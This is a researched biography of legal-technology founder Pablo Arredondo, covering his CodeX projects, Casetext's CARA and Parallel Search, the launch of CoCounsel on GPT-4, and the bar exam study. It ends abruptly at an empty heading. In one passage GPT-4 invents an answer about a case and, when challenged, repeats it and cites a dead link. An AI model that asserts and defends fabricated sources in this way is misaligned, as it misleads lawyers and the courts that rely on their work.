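# Pablo Arredondo: career in legal technology, from Stanford CodeX and Casetext to Thomson Reuters and Clio

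## Education, patent litigation and first legal research projects

Pablo Arredondo is an American lawyer who left patent litigation to build legal research software. On 31 August 2026 he joined Clio, a Canadian company whose software law firms use to run their practices, as senior vice president, judiciary, to extend its technology into the courts (LawNext, 2026). He is best known as a co-founder of Casetext, a legal research company that began in 2013 and that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023. There he helped create CARA, which the legal technology news site LawNext calls the first brief analyzer. CARA reads an uploaded brief, the written argument that a party files with a court, and suggests relevant cases that the brief does not cite. He also helped create CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

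### How American lawyers find and cite cases

American courts decide cases largely by following earlier ones. A lawyer who argues that the law requires some result must cite a decision in which a court said so, preferably a higher court in the same jurisdiction, and check that no later court has overturned it. Legal research means finding those decisions among millions. Lawyers check them with a citator, an index of the later opinions that cite a given case, with notes on how each one treated it.

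Court opinions are public documents, but for decades most lawyers reached them through two subscription databases, Lexis and Westlaw. Subscriptions paid partly for editors at both companies, who read and summarised the cases. In Fortune's *A startup tries to hack the law* (2013), the investor Keith Rabois, a former lawyer, complained that keyword searches only sometimes turned up relevant results and that using human editors was very expensive. Jake Heller, who later founded Casetext with Arredondo, recalled needing a Lexis account just to read essential court documents. Both men were promoting alternatives to the big databases, so they had an interest in criticising them. But Li's ABA Journal profile, *Jake Heller, Pablo Arredondo and Laura Safdie*, also described sophisticated research tools as "sometimes prohibitively expensive" for lawyers in small practices.

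CoCounsel relies on a large language model, a technology that came much later than Arredondo's first projects. A large language model, such as GPT-4, is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and a computer adjusts the model's internal settings to improve the predictions. The trained model can summarise a contract or answer questions about a transcript, although nobody programmed it for either task. It can also hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement or an invented source as real. Arredondo's first projects used no such model and relied instead on habits of legal writing so regular that a short program could search for them.

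### From genetics to patent law

As an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, Arredondo worked as a laboratory assistant at the Human Genome Center of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory during the height of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence all human DNA. In Stanford Law School's *Startup Snapshot*, a 2015 profile, he said that an interest in genetics had led him to bioethics and then to law, and that he was particularly indebted to the geneticist Carl Friddle.

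He graduated from Berkeley in 2001, with a degree in political science according to his entry in The Org, an online business directory. He then spent a year at the Center for Bioethics in the University of Pennsylvania's medical school. His subject there was the legal aspects of the genetic modification of organisms by corporations, according to his entry in Stanford Law School's directory. He graduated from Stanford Law School in 2005 and joined the New York and California bars.

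Arredondo went into patent litigation and spent five years at two large firms, Kirkland & Ellis and Quinn Emanuel. He represented technology companies in trial courts and on appeal, and also took some copyright, trademark and pro bono criminal matters. In a 2018 MyShingle interview, *Lawyer to Legal Tech Entrepreneur*, he recalled constantly comparing the technology of clients such as Apple with the tools their lawyers used to represent them. "I hated basically all of the technology we used to litigate," he said, including the document management system and the software for searching electronic evidence. He added that the partners had "varying levels of interest" in his opinions.

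The order of the two jobs is less certain than most short biographies suggest. Stanford Law School's *A Discussion with Casetext Co-Founders Jake Heller, JD ’10, and Pablo Arredondo* puts Kirkland & Ellis before his first start-up and does not mention Quinn Emanuel. Law360's *Pablo Arredondo (New York, NY)* lists him at Quinn Emanuel in two Texas patent suits brought by Microlinc, one against Intel dated November 2007 and one against Sony's games business dated June 2013. Given the later date, he may have returned to practice at Quinn Emanuel after the start-up closed and stayed until about the time Casetext began, but the dates may refer to the lawsuits rather than to his work on them.

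### Occam

Arredondo co-founded the start-up Occam to build a new kind of legal research engine. Ordinary search engines of the time used only the words in the search box. Occam also asked lawyers to upload the digitised record of their case, which it used to rank the results for that case. Suppose two lawyers search for "notice", one defending a chip maker accused of infringing a patent and the other fighting an eviction. A keyword engine would give them the same list. An engine that also had their case files could show the patent lawyer decisions about warning an infringer first, and show the eviction lawyer decisions about warning a tenant first.

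Occam raised a seed round, a small first investment to fund an early version of its product, and Stanford Law School describes the company as backed by Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm. It never reached a Series A, the larger round that usually follows. Arredondo called Occam one of the exhilarating experiences of his life and "too painful to talk about". The company did not last, but CARA later used the same idea of starting from a document the lawyer already had.

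Sources disagree about when Occam began. Arredondo gave 2010 in the Stanford profile, while The Org lists October 2009 to March 2011. Other evidence points to late 2009 or 2010. He graduated in 2005 and practised for five years, which suggests about 2010. He also said that he turned to legal informatics, the use of computing to organise, search and analyse legal materials, a few months after reading a book he had received in 2009. LawNext (2026), which interviewed him in February, soon after he had left Thomson Reuters, counted "16 years of nonstop pursuit". All of this would fit if he started work in late 2009 and the company took shape in 2010, but his own date is the better one to cite.

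### The fellowship at CodeX

Arredondo also became a fellow at CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, a research centre at Stanford Law School. The only precise starting date, December 2009, again comes from The Org, which gives no source. The date is plausible given when he took up the field, but nothing from Stanford confirms it. CodeX lists his project among those of its non-residential fellows, which helps explain how he could hold the position while running companies.

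Sources also differ on his current Stanford title. Clio called him a fellow when it announced his appointment in August 2026, and The Global Legal Post's *Canadian AI legal management platform Clio hires Casetext co-founder as SVP* reported that he "remains a fellow". Stanford's directory lists him that same month as a "CodeX Affiliate", and Stanford is the better authority on its own titles. Stanford Law School did call him a fellow on *Pablo Arredondo*, a speaker page for a 2018 conference, so the most likely explanation is that his title has since changed and his professional biography was not updated.

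### Explanatory parentheticals

At CodeX he looked for patterns in judicial opinions that software could put to use. The first was the explanatory parenthetical, the short note in brackets after a case citation in which a judge says what the cited case decided. Lawyers write them too, and law schools teach the form; The Writing Center at Georgetown Law's *Parentheticals* (2026) is a recent student handout on it. Here is an invented citation of the kind a judge might write:

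> *Rivera v. Northgate Shipping Co.*, 1200 F.3d 45, 51 (9th Cir. 2009) (holding that an employer may not read a worker's private email without consent)

Neither the case nor volume 1200 of the series exists. The first part gives the names of the parties, the volume of the Federal Reporter (third series), the page on which the decision starts, the relevant page, the court and the year. A search engine can use this information to work out that one opinion cites another, but not why. In the second set of brackets, someone with legal training explains the reason in plain words.

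To collect such notes, a program looks for text in the form of a citation, checks whether it is followed by a bracket that opens with a word such as "holding", and copies everything up to the closing bracket. It then files the copied words under *Rivera*, the case they describe, rather than under the later opinion that contained them. A lawyer who searches for "employer email consent" then searches a one-line summary of *Rivera* rather than forty pages that might mention email only in passing. The opening word is also useful, because "distinguishing" would show that the court found the earlier case too different to govern the one it was deciding.

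CALI, an organisation for computer-assisted legal instruction, published the abstract of a conference talk about this project. The abstract does not name the speaker, but the work is plainly Arredondo's or very close to it. It describes a CodeX fellowship project that had extracted hundreds of thousands of parentheticals from federal case law. The speaker proposed using them to fill a citator automatically. It would cover only some cases, but it could record treatment milder than an outright overruling or other strongly negative treatment.

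The method has limits. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) sorts parentheticals into five kinds, and one of them, the bare descriptive label (such as "habeas corpus proceeding"), has no opening "-ing" word for a program to catch. It is also unclear whether a parenthetical inside an opinion counts as part of the court's holding or as dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts, according to The Second Draft, a periodical for teachers of legal writing. A lawyer who finds *Rivera* through a parenthetical still has to read the case.

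Arredondo published *Harvesting and Utilizing Explanatory Parentheticals* in the South Carolina Law Review in 2018. Demir and Canbaz cite a 2015 version with the same title in Legal Information Review, so the work seems to have been in print three years earlier. They cite it for the point that parentheticals are regular enough for software to harvest accurately and in bulk. Building on that regularity, they had a language model generate 3,396 claims in the style of parentheticals, most of them deliberately wrong or unsupported, and asked seven models to check each claim against the full text of the decision. The best model was right 97 per cent of the time, but across all seven, the models accepted 15.4 per cent of the claims for which the decision offered no support.

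The best independent evidence of his part in the idea comes from the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. In 2022 it added judge-written summaries to 370,000 opinions. Lissner (2022), in *Important Opinions on CourtListener are Now Summarized by the Top Experts*, credited Arredondo with prototyping the concept at CodeX and Casetext with the first full implementation. He credited Faiz Surani and Varun Iyer, two researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with most of the work on CourtListener's version. That version discards bad summaries, groups the rest by what they say and ranks the groups, partly by the importance of the opinion in which the summary appears. *Strickland v. Washington*, the leading case on incompetent defence lawyers, had 1,732 summaries in 214 groups. The whole collection held just over a million,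 or about three for each opinion covered, so famous cases have far more than readers need and many obscure ones have none. Palin (2025), in *A Faster, Smarter, Unified Case Law Experience*, reported that the feature was still there when CourtListener rebuilt its case pages.

### WellSettled

The second pattern was a stock phrase. Judges often introduce an undisputed rule with "It is well settled that" or "It is well established that". Stanford Law School's *Wellsettled*, the CodeX page for the project, compares these phrases to start codons, the short DNA sequences that mark where a gene's instructions begin. In this comparison, the common law is a genome and its settled principles are genes, which a computer can find by searching for the opening phrases. The comparison recalls Arredondo's time at the Human Genome Center. The project needed only simple programming. He had taught himself to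 write scripts that search text for a pattern, to store the results in a database and to build a basic web page on top of it.

The result was WellSettled.com, which he prototyped in 2013 and developed further with Mark Bowman, another CodeX fellow. LawNext (2014) described a site that collected parentheticals, statements of settled principle, and sentences that summarised a case without brackets. Its reviewer, the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, searched for "public records" and got 30 settled principles. One, from a California court, was that the media have no greater right of access to public records than the general public. Another, from Florida, concerned when such records are admissible as evidence. These principles answer unrelated questions, and users had to sort the results themselves. The site also lacked the full text of the opinions, so it sent users to free sites such as Casetext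 and CourtListener. The site's own description was "somewhere between a prototype and a beta".

It did help legal researchers find cases to cite for rules so well accepted that courts rarely argue about them. If a judge writes that such a rule "is well settled", researchers can cite that case. The phrase records only the judge's view at the time, and a later court or a new statute can change the rule.

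Arredondo named as an inspiration Ed Walters, the chief executive of the research company Fastcase, whose BadLawBot also mined opinions, searching for places where courts noted that a case had been reversed or overruled. WellSettled had closed by January 2018, when Ambrogi (2018) reported that Casetext was launching a much larger version. Casetext had more than 2.3 million parentheticals, compared with about 400,000 on the old site, along with over 100,000 statements of settled law.

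Arredondo has said that he learned just enough coding to build a prototype search engine, and that things might have gone differently if he had only had an idea to show. Paul Lomio, the director of Stanford's law library, had encouraged him since he entered the field. Once Arredondo had a prototype, Lomio introduced him to Heller, a lawyer who had been programming since grade school and was looking for co-founders.

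## Casetext before GPT-4

Heller got the idea for Casetext at Stanford Law School, where he met public service lawyers through a clinic. They told him they could afford only 20 minutes of Lexis a day, according to *Jake Heller's Casetext*, a 2015 Stanford Law School profile. He thought lawyers could build an annotated library of court opinions the way volunteers had built Wikipedia and Yelp, which were free to read. After a clerkship, he became an associate at Ropes & Gray, a large law firm, and offered to build the library there in his spare time. His employers wondered whether he had enough work to do, he recalled on *AI Exits and Perspectives*, a podcast by Orrick, a law firm that advised Casetext.

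He quit in April 2013. Three days later he had a ten-minute interview at Y Combinator, a programme that gives start-ups money and advice, and it accepted him that evening. The first version of Casetext, in May, was a single page containing *Loving v. Virginia*, the Supreme Court decision that struck down bans on interracial marriage. Friends had helped him annotate it, according to The Legal Pioneer's *Casetext takes on the legal research giants* (2014).

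### Arredondo's place among the founders

Arredondo joined the company slightly later. When the site opened to the public in July, LawNext's *New Legal Research Site Combines Case Law with Crowdsourcing* (2013) described it as the work of Heller and Joanna Huey, a former president of the Harvard Law Review, and did not mention Arredondo. Ambrogi (2018), in *LawNext Episode 3*, wrote that Heller launched the company in May 2013 and that Arredondo "joined him soon after". Laura Safdie, a litigator and a friend of Heller's, joined after him and became chief operating officer. Later accounts name Heller, Arredondo and Safdie, but not Huey, as the co-founders.

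A 2015 Stanford Law School profile lists Arredondo as vice president, legal research, and in it he refers to Heller as "our co-founder and CEO". Arredondo remained vice president until at least 2017. Later biographies call him a co-founder, and TalksOnLaw's *A.I. in Legal Research* also lists him as chief legal research officer, the post he held in 2018. He was chief product officer by 2021 and chief innovation officer by 2022. Including or omitting "co-founder" is defensible. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and start-ups often give it to people who join in the first months, but the original idea was Heller's and Casetext already existed when Arredondo joined.

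Arredondo had been extracting information from legal documents, but he told Stanford that Heller had shown him the power of the information "within the brains of lawyers themselves". Casetext tried Heller's approach first.

### A free library with lawyers' commentary

On the 2013 site, the left half of each case page showed the opinion, below a list of basic facts and a summary that any registered user could edit. On the right, users could attach comments, related cases and links to articles to the whole opinion or to a single paragraph. Other users voted on these additions, and the most popular rose to the top. If enough lawyers took part, volunteers would produce the kind of notes that Westlaw and Lexis paid editors to write.

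By 2015 Casetext was moving from comments on individual cases to full articles. That June it launched LegalPad, a tool for writing about the law. When a lawyer typed "Brown v. Boa", LegalPad filled in *Brown v. Board of Education* with the correct citation and a link to the opinion, although Casetext was still fixing bugs in this feature. The lawyer could open the opinion next to the draft and insert a quotation with a click. Casetext then sent the finished article to readers interested in that field of law and linked to it from the page of every case the article discussed. LawNext (2015) reported that the company planned to phase out the individual annotations it had started with.

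By early 2015, Casetext had raised $8.8 million in two rounds: a $1.8 million seed round in October 2013, after leaving Y Combinator, and a $7 million Series A in early 2015, led by the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures. Ambrogi (2015), in *Crowdsourced Research Site Casetext Raises $7M Series A Financing*, listed among the investors Thomas Glocer, a former chief executive of Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext eight years later. Casetext needed writers as well as readers. Arredondo told Stanford that the site had over 10,000 visitors a day, which roughly fits Heller's figure of 350,000 readers a month, but neither figure shows how many people wrote for it.

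### Why lawyers did not contribute

Heller explained years later that lawyers bill by the hour, so writing for a free website costs them money. In LawNext's *The Failure of Crowdsourcing in Law (So Far, At Least)* (2015), he also blamed the annotation format, saying "attorneys don't write that way". Other start-ups had the same trouble, including Mootus, founded in 2013, where lawyers could post legal questions for others to answer with citations. Its co-founder found that lawyers would post questions but that even unemployed new lawyers would not answer them.

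Arredondo did some of the recruiting himself. He asked the blogger behind Simple Justice, a criminal defence blog, for permission to republish its posts on Casetext. The blogger disliked Westlaw and Lexis and so agreed, but thought the project naive. Simple Justice's *Can Casetext Carry Collaboration?* (2015) argued that practising lawyers would not give their expertise away, leaving mainly law professors and publicity-seeking lawyers to contribute. It also argued that a majority of self-selected contributors could be wrong about the law, and that someone who relied on their advice in an encounter with the police could get killed. LegalPad made writing easier but solved neither problem. Heller removed the blog's posts from Casetext after reading the criticism.

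Heller told Orrick he still did not know whether such a site could never work for lawyers or whether Casetext had done it badly. Safdie said the company had done better with articles law firms had already written, which it linked to the cases they discussed. Those links later helped Casetext build a product that did not depend on volunteers.

### CARA

Heller used to ask lawyers to describe their ideal research tool. One idea was to drop a brief into a window and get back a list of cases to read. Most lawyers told him this would be wonderful but was probably impossible. According to Li, Arredondo thought it could be done. He had already tried at Occam to connect a lawyer's own documents to a search engine.

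The result was CARA, short for Case Analysis Research Assistant. A lawyer uploaded a brief as a Word document or PDF, and the software extracted the text and the citations. It measured how much the brief discussed each case and gave less weight to cases that lawyers cite constantly for points of procedure, such as *Celotex*, a Supreme Court decision on when a judge can decide a lawsuit without a trial.

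CARA then searched for cases connected to those in the brief. Some connections were direct, because one opinion cited the other. Arredondo told 3 Geeks' *Say Hello to Casetext's CARA* (2016) that the software also used "soft citation" relationships, in which a third opinion cites two cases that do not cite each other. For example, if many later opinions cite the invented *Rivera* case, about a worker's email, alongside a case about recording office telephone calls, CARA could suggest the telephone case to a lawyer whose brief cites only *Rivera*. Casetext had also collected legal commentary for human readers, and according to LawNext's *New Casetext Feature Finds Cases* (2016), CARA counted how often those articles discussed two cases together.

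CARA ranked the results by comparing the brief's full text with the text of the cases. It used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that identifies topics from words that tend to appear in the same documents. The final list left out every case the brief already cited. For each suggestion, CARA showed the passage that other opinions cited most, a link to a law firm's article, and a short summary taken from the explanatory parentheticals that Arredondo had studied at CodeX.

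Lawyers could run an opponent's brief through CARA to find cases the other side had left out, or check their own before filing it. When Arredondo trained law clerks at the federal court for the Northern District of California, they told him that their draft opinions invariably cited decisions neither side had mentioned, according to Dewey B Strategic (2016), a blog about legal information.

CARA relied on citations. Heller said it was less effective for cases under a year old, since few later opinions would have cited them yet. Until 2018, it also could not analyse a document that cited no cases. An update that year, described in LawNext's *Casetext Just Made Legal Research A Whole Lot Smarter* (2018), let lawyers upload a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, even if it contained no citations.

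#### How well it worked

*Putting Casetext's CARA to the Test* (Arredondo and Strauss, 2016) described the company's own trial. Arredondo and Strauss ran CARA on 6,153 lower-court decisions that a higher court had overturned, to see whether it would suggest cases that the higher court later cited and the lower court had not. It did so for 40 per cent of the decisions. For *United States v. Pink*, a New York decision from 1940, CARA suggested *United States v. Belmont*, which the Supreme Court called "determinative of the present controversy" when it reversed the New York court two years later.

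The result is less impressive than it looks. CARA learned from later opinions which cases belong together, so if the higher court's later opinion was in the database during the test, CARA had access to part of the answer. Arredondo and Strauss do not say whether they removed that opinion, how many of CARA's suggestions were irrelevant, or how CARA compared with an ordinary keyword search. The test shows that CARA could retrieve important cases, but in a live dispute it would have no later opinion to draw on.

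#### Launch, customers and awards

Casetext gave CARA a limited launch in July 2016, at the annual conference of the American Association of Law Libraries, and released it widely that October. CARA was the main feature of the company's first paid subscription. Basic research remained free, and Arredondo said judges would also get CARA free. By 2017 more than 100 small and medium-sized firms had signed up, along with about a dozen of the 200 largest American firms. In a press release, Casetext listed Quinn Emanuel, where Arredondo had once worked, among its customers. In March 2017 the company raised another $12 million in a round led by Canvas Ventures, according to LawNext's *Legal Research Company Casetext Closes $12 Million in Funding* (2017).

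The law librarians' association named CARA its new product of the year in 2017. Ambrogi (2017), in *Law Librarians Name Casetext's CARA New Product of the Year*, reported that the award went to Arredondo "for his development of CARA", while Casetext's release said he would receive it on the company's behalf. Casetext was the only legal technology company among the 61 "Technology Pioneers" the World Economic Forum named in 2018, according to LawNext's *World Economic Forum's List of Technology Pioneers* (2018). That award went to the company, although a later biography of Arredondo lists the Forum among the bodies that recognised his innovations.

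Heller gave the clearest account of who did what. In Bay, *Take Two*, he called Arredondo "the brainchild behind CARA" but said the biggest surprise was how the data science team had made real an idea he had thought was probably impossible. Arredondo therefore deserves much of the credit for the concept and the use of parentheticals, and his colleagues deserve credit for most of the engineering.

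### Parallel Search

CARA still relied on shared words and citations. In February 2020 Casetext launched Compose, which helped lawyers draft briefs and included a new semantic search called Parallel Search. Parallel Search matched passages by meaning even when they shared no keywords, and it became a separate product that June. Lexis and Westlaw had long let lawyers type ordinary sentences, but still searched for the words in them. Arredondo called this "casual Friday in the prison of the keyword" in Dewey B Strategic's *Bringing Neural Nets to the Law*.

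He illustrated the difference with emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, using a version of the technology that searched a firm's own documents. A search for "I feel uneasy about this" found an email that read "That scares me a bit." A keyword search would not connect the two sentences because they have no words in common. *Legal research no longer limited to keywords* (Goldstein, 2020) gave an example from court opinions, in which a lawyer searching for a statement about the right to protest could find one that "citizens have a right to voice dissent from government policies". The article appeared on SCOTUSblog, a site about the Supreme Court that had a partnership with Casetext.

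*Transformer-Based Language Models for Similar Text Retrieval and Ranking* (Qadrud-Din, Bah Rabiou and colleagues, 2020) explained how Casetext's machine learning team built search of this kind. The team started with BERT, a language model design published by Google, and trained a model to fill in hidden words in 750 million sentences from American court opinions. They then used the model to turn each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Lawyers rated pairs of sentences as good or bad matches, and further training on those ratings moved sentences with similar meanings closer together. The system also turned each query into a vector and retrieved the nearest sentences. A second model then compared the query directly with each result and put the best matches first.

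Many earlier systems also used language models, but only to reorder the results of a keyword search, so the model never processed a passage that had no words in common with the query. Qadrud-Din and colleagues removed the keyword search. They tested their system with 200 legal queries on 8 million sentences and asked lawyers to grade the results. On a scale where 1 means the best possible ranking, the top five results scored 0.81, against 0.67 for a standard keyword method. Combining the two methods raised the score very slightly. Casetext ran the test itself, and only one lawyer graded each result.

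Arredondo is not among the paper's seven authors. He explained the product to lawyers and the press, and he credited Google with the breakthroughs that made it possible. He also said that Parallel Search, which started from a single sentence, was not a new version of CARA, which started from a whole brief.

LawNext's *Law Librarians Name Casetext Compose New Product of the Year* (2021) reported that Compose won the law librarians' award in 2021, the second for a Casetext product. Casetext said its own study found that Compose cut the time needed to write a brief by 76 per cent. The company raised $8.2 million from a law firm in 2020, and a $25 million round became public in 2022, according to LawNext's *How a Startup Evolves* (2023). Heller told Orrick that Casetext had about 10,000 clients before it released CoCounsel, including 60 of the country's largest law firms.

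Some courts also used Parallel Search, which Casetext had built for litigators and never marketed to judges. In LawNext's *Pablo Arredondo, Casetext Cofounder and Legal AI Pioneer, Joins Clio* (2026), Arredondo recalled noticing that these courts had started using it on their own, but he gave no figures. Some of these users may have already known the company, since it had offered courts CARA for free and he had trained clerks in California.

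## GPT-4, the bar exam paper and the launch of CoCounsel

Parallel Search could find a relevant passage, but a lawyer still had to read it and write the memo. Casetext tried OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, because it could write fluent text. In *AI and the Practice of Law*, an early 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Arredondo recalled being impressed and then realising within ten minutes that lawyers could not rely on it. Casetext stayed with search for another two years.

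### Early access to GPT-4

Arredondo dates the change to 16 September 2022, when he and Heller saw a demonstration of GPT-4. OpenAI released the model to the public on 14 March 2023. LawNext reported that Casetext got early access after signing a $20,000 "innovation license" with OpenAI. Arredondo said OpenAI did not charge for using the model during that early period, so the fee may have covered only the license.

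Other accounts point to a later date. According to National Magazine's *Law's AI revolution is here*, OpenAI approached Casetext in October. Arredondo spoke of having "six weeks before ChatGPT came out", which would also mean October, since ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. But he was describing demonstrations to a small group of OpenAI-approved outsiders, so he may have meant the time he had for those. In 2026 he put the gap between access and ChatGPT's release at ten weeks, which fits September.

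The founders also disagree about how fast they changed course. Arredondo said they had turned the whole company around within 12 hours, but later in the same interview he said 48. According to eChai Ventures' *The Pivot Changes Everything*, Heller described a weekend of testing, and on the podcast The Slow Hunch he described a two-week change of direction. 16 September was a Friday, so they probably decided that weekend and spent the next two weeks reorganising the company.

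Casetext had used its earlier language models only for search. GPT-4 could also summarise documents or put events in order from a written instruction alone. Arredondo spent the first three days trying requests in a Slack channel connected to the model. In 48 hours, he and Heller listed 74 possible legal uses, any one of which, he told LawNext, "would have been a company in the old world". LawNext dates the list to just after CoCounsel's debut, but it makes more sense in the first days of access, before Casetext had chosen what to build.

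He also found early that GPT-4's main problem was believable false answers. When he asked it about a case he had worked on, its false answer was so convincing that he doubted his own memory. After he objected, the model repeated the claim and gave a dead link as proof.

In return for access, Casetext gave OpenAI feedback from lawyers. Some Casetext attorneys helped with GPT-4's final training, including on how to describe the way a document relies on a case. Casetext also needed a version without some of the usual content filters, because court records are full of violence and racist language.

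### From beta test to launch

Casetext set up a Trust Team that spent its days trying to make the product fail, looking for invented cases, wrong answers and quotations from the wrong case. Arredondo recalled that the beta version had 16 or more "skills", the company's word for tasks. Casetext launched with seven and held back the rest, including a popular tool for building timelines, because they had not passed its tests. Thomson Reuters, which now owns the product, lists timelines among the first capabilities in its product history, *From capability to confidence*, but press coverage of the launch supports Arredondo's account.

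Casetext released CoCounsel on 1 March 2023, 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Arredondo and Heller presented it on MSNBC's *Morning Joe*. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm with 500 lawyers, was already using it throughout the firm. Legal IT Insider's *Casetext unveils AI legal assistant* reported that Casetext could not yet say which OpenAI model CoCounsel used. After GPT-4's release, Casetext confirmed that this was the model, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023).

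Heller called CoCounsel "the first of its kind". Legal IT Insider pointed out that the law firm Allen & Overy had adopted Harvey, another assistant built on OpenAI's technology, a month earlier. Thomson Reuters now makes the narrower claim that CoCounsel was the first legal assistant powered by GPT-4.

Casetext said that more than 400 lawyers had tested the product and that the Trust Team had spent nearly 4,000 hours "training and fine-tuning" its output, using over 30,000 legal questions, or less than eight minutes a question. In machine learning, fine-tuning usually means training a model further on chosen examples, but Arredondo said Casetext had no fine-tuned version of GPT-4. The team presumably spent the hours writing instructions for the model and checking its answers. Casetext's figures do not include an error rate.

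### What CoCounsel did at launch

At first each skill had its own button. LawNext's *Casetext Launches Co-Counsel, Its OpenAI-Based Legal Assistant* (2023) described all seven skills, and Ambrogi tried several of them the day before the launch.

To get a research memo, a lawyer typed a legal question and received a written answer that cited cases. Ambrogi asked whether the governor of Massachusetts is subject to the state's public records law. Many people there think a decision by the state's highest court settled the matter, but the memo described it as a grey area. Ambrogi was pleasantly surprised. He also lobbies for the state's newspapers and had long argued the same thing, so his approval is weak evidence that the memo was right.

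For document review, a lawyer uploaded files and asked several questions about them. CoCounsel produced a table with a row for each document and a column for each question, and the lawyer could click through to an explanation of any answer. Ambrogi uploaded some Massachusetts bills and asked three questions. The answers to two were close to what he knew the bills contained. The third question was whether any bill would affect the newspaper business. CoCounsel could not reach an answer for any of the bills, although some clearly would affect it. Ambrogi partly blamed his own vague wording.

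One related skill searched a larger collection, one question at a time, and another summarised long documents. The California Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, used CoCounsel to go through case files of thousands of pages, where it could look for signs such as a witness who had first identified somebody else. Heller told Stanford Law School that the project believed it had halved a four-year backlog.

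The deposition skill helped lawyers prepare to question a witness under oath before trial. It suggested topics, let the lawyer change them, and then drafted questions. During the beta test, one large company wanted to search an expert witness's old reports and testimony for contradictions to use in cross-examination. Arredondo found this one of the most exciting uses because it was central to a litigator's work, but Casetext had not made it a standard feature a year after the launch.

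The last two skills dealt with contracts. One extracted facts such as the parties and dates, and the other compared a draft with the client's own rules. If a company required Delaware law to govern its contracts and a supplier sent a draft that specified New York law, CoCounsel would find the clause, report that it broke the rule and propose a redline, a marked-up correction. For these two skills, Ambrogi saw only a demonstration by Heller and Arredondo.

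Users could also chat freely with the model, but only after switching off a setting called "Safety Mode", which reminded them that those answers were less trustworthy. Casetext decided early on not to sell CoCounsel to people representing themselves because, Arredondo said, a memo can look finished to someone who does not know the exceptions a lawyer would spot. By early 2024, solo lawyers and small firms paid about $200 a month for CoCounsel.

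### Finding the cases before answering

A language model working alone does not look anything up, so it can invent cases. To limit this, CoCounsel used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds real documents and the model then answers from them. Ambrogi's question about the governor would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. Parallel Search looked for relevant passages in court opinions.
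2. CoCounsel sent those passages to GPT-4 with the question and an instruction to answer only from them.
3. GPT-4 wrote the memo and cited the opinions it had used.
4. Conventional software checked that any quoted words really appeared in the cited opinion, and CoCounsel added links to the opinions.
5. The lawyer opened the links and read the cases.

The second step gives the model text to work from, so its answer depends less on guesswork. The fourth step catches invented quotations without relying on GPT-4 to check its own output. Arredondo said of a linked case, "It can't not be a real case."

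He did not extend that guarantee to the answer. He said CoCounsel could misread what a judge had written or misunderstand what the user wanted, and he spoke of keeping hallucination to a "de minimis" (negligible) amount rather than eliminating it. CoCounsel can also fail if the search misses the decision that controls the question, because GPT-4 will then write a polished memo from the wrong cases. If the memo quotes an argument that the court went on to reject, the quotation will still pass the check because the words are in the opinion.

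The podcast's host asked whether Casetext had a maximum error rate and whether it could promise that users would never have an embarrassing moment in court. Arredondo gave no figure and said nobody could promise that about a human lawyer either. He described constant testing and a weekly meeting about complaints. He had already said in Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), an interview published seven weeks after the launch, that the technology needed a lawyer's oversight and was "not a robot lawyer". At the launch, Heller had made a stronger claim, telling Legal IT Insider that the safeguards included ensuring that CoCounsel did not hallucinate.

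### The bar exam paper

GPT-4's release on 14 March came with the claim that it had passed a simulated bar exam. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito, Shang Gao and Arredondo ran the test. Katz and Bommarito were fellows at CodeX with posts at Chicago-Kent College of Law. Gao and Arredondo worked for Casetext, which had been selling a GPT-4 product for two weeks.

Bommarito and Katz (2022) had already tested an earlier model, GPT-3.5, in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*. They gave it a practice version of the multiple-choice part of the Uniform Bar Examination, running 107 sample exams with different instructions and settings. With the best combination, which asked the model to rank its top three answers, it got 50.3 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 68 per cent for the average student. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model would pass this part "in the near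 future".

For GPT-4 they tested all three parts. The multiple-choice part has 200 questions. The essay part has six questions, and the practical part has two tasks, such as writing a memo from a supplied file of facts and law. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, the journal version of a draft from March 2023, reported these scores:

| Part | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
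|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Practical writing | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

The pass mark varies by state from 260 to 273, so GPT-4 passed everywhere that uses the exam. It answered 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It did best in contracts, at 88.1 per cent, and worst in civil procedure, at 61.1 per cent. It trailed the average student in constitutional law and torts. GPT-3.5 scored 45.1 per cent on the same questions, which is a better comparison with GPT-4 than the earlier 50.3 per cent, because that score came from a different practice exam and the best combination of instructions and settings.

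The exam questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI ran a check for the researchers and found no sign of this, but nobody outside the company could repeat the check. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical study of language models in legal practice, objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training data or methods. It added that passing one exam is weak evidence of how a model would handle real legal problems.

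The written answers were harder to mark. The researchers gave GPT-4 each essay sub-question separately, lightly reworded as a full sentence. Two of the four researchers then agreed on marks by comparing its answers with "good" answers by real candidates, published by state bars. The paper describes these markers only as a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions. The second description fits Arredondo, a member of two state bars, but the paper does not identify him as a marker. The essays received an average of 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is usually a pass. Mistakes included a wrong answer about which court could hear a case and a muddled account of the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult property law rule.

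Katz and colleagues acknowledged they could not reproduce the official marking. The points in the table match a simple proportion, since 4.2 out of 6 and 84 out of 120 are both 70 per cent. Real examiners adjust written scores to match the spread of the multiple-choice results, so a candidate with the same marks could receive a different total.

### The 90th percentile

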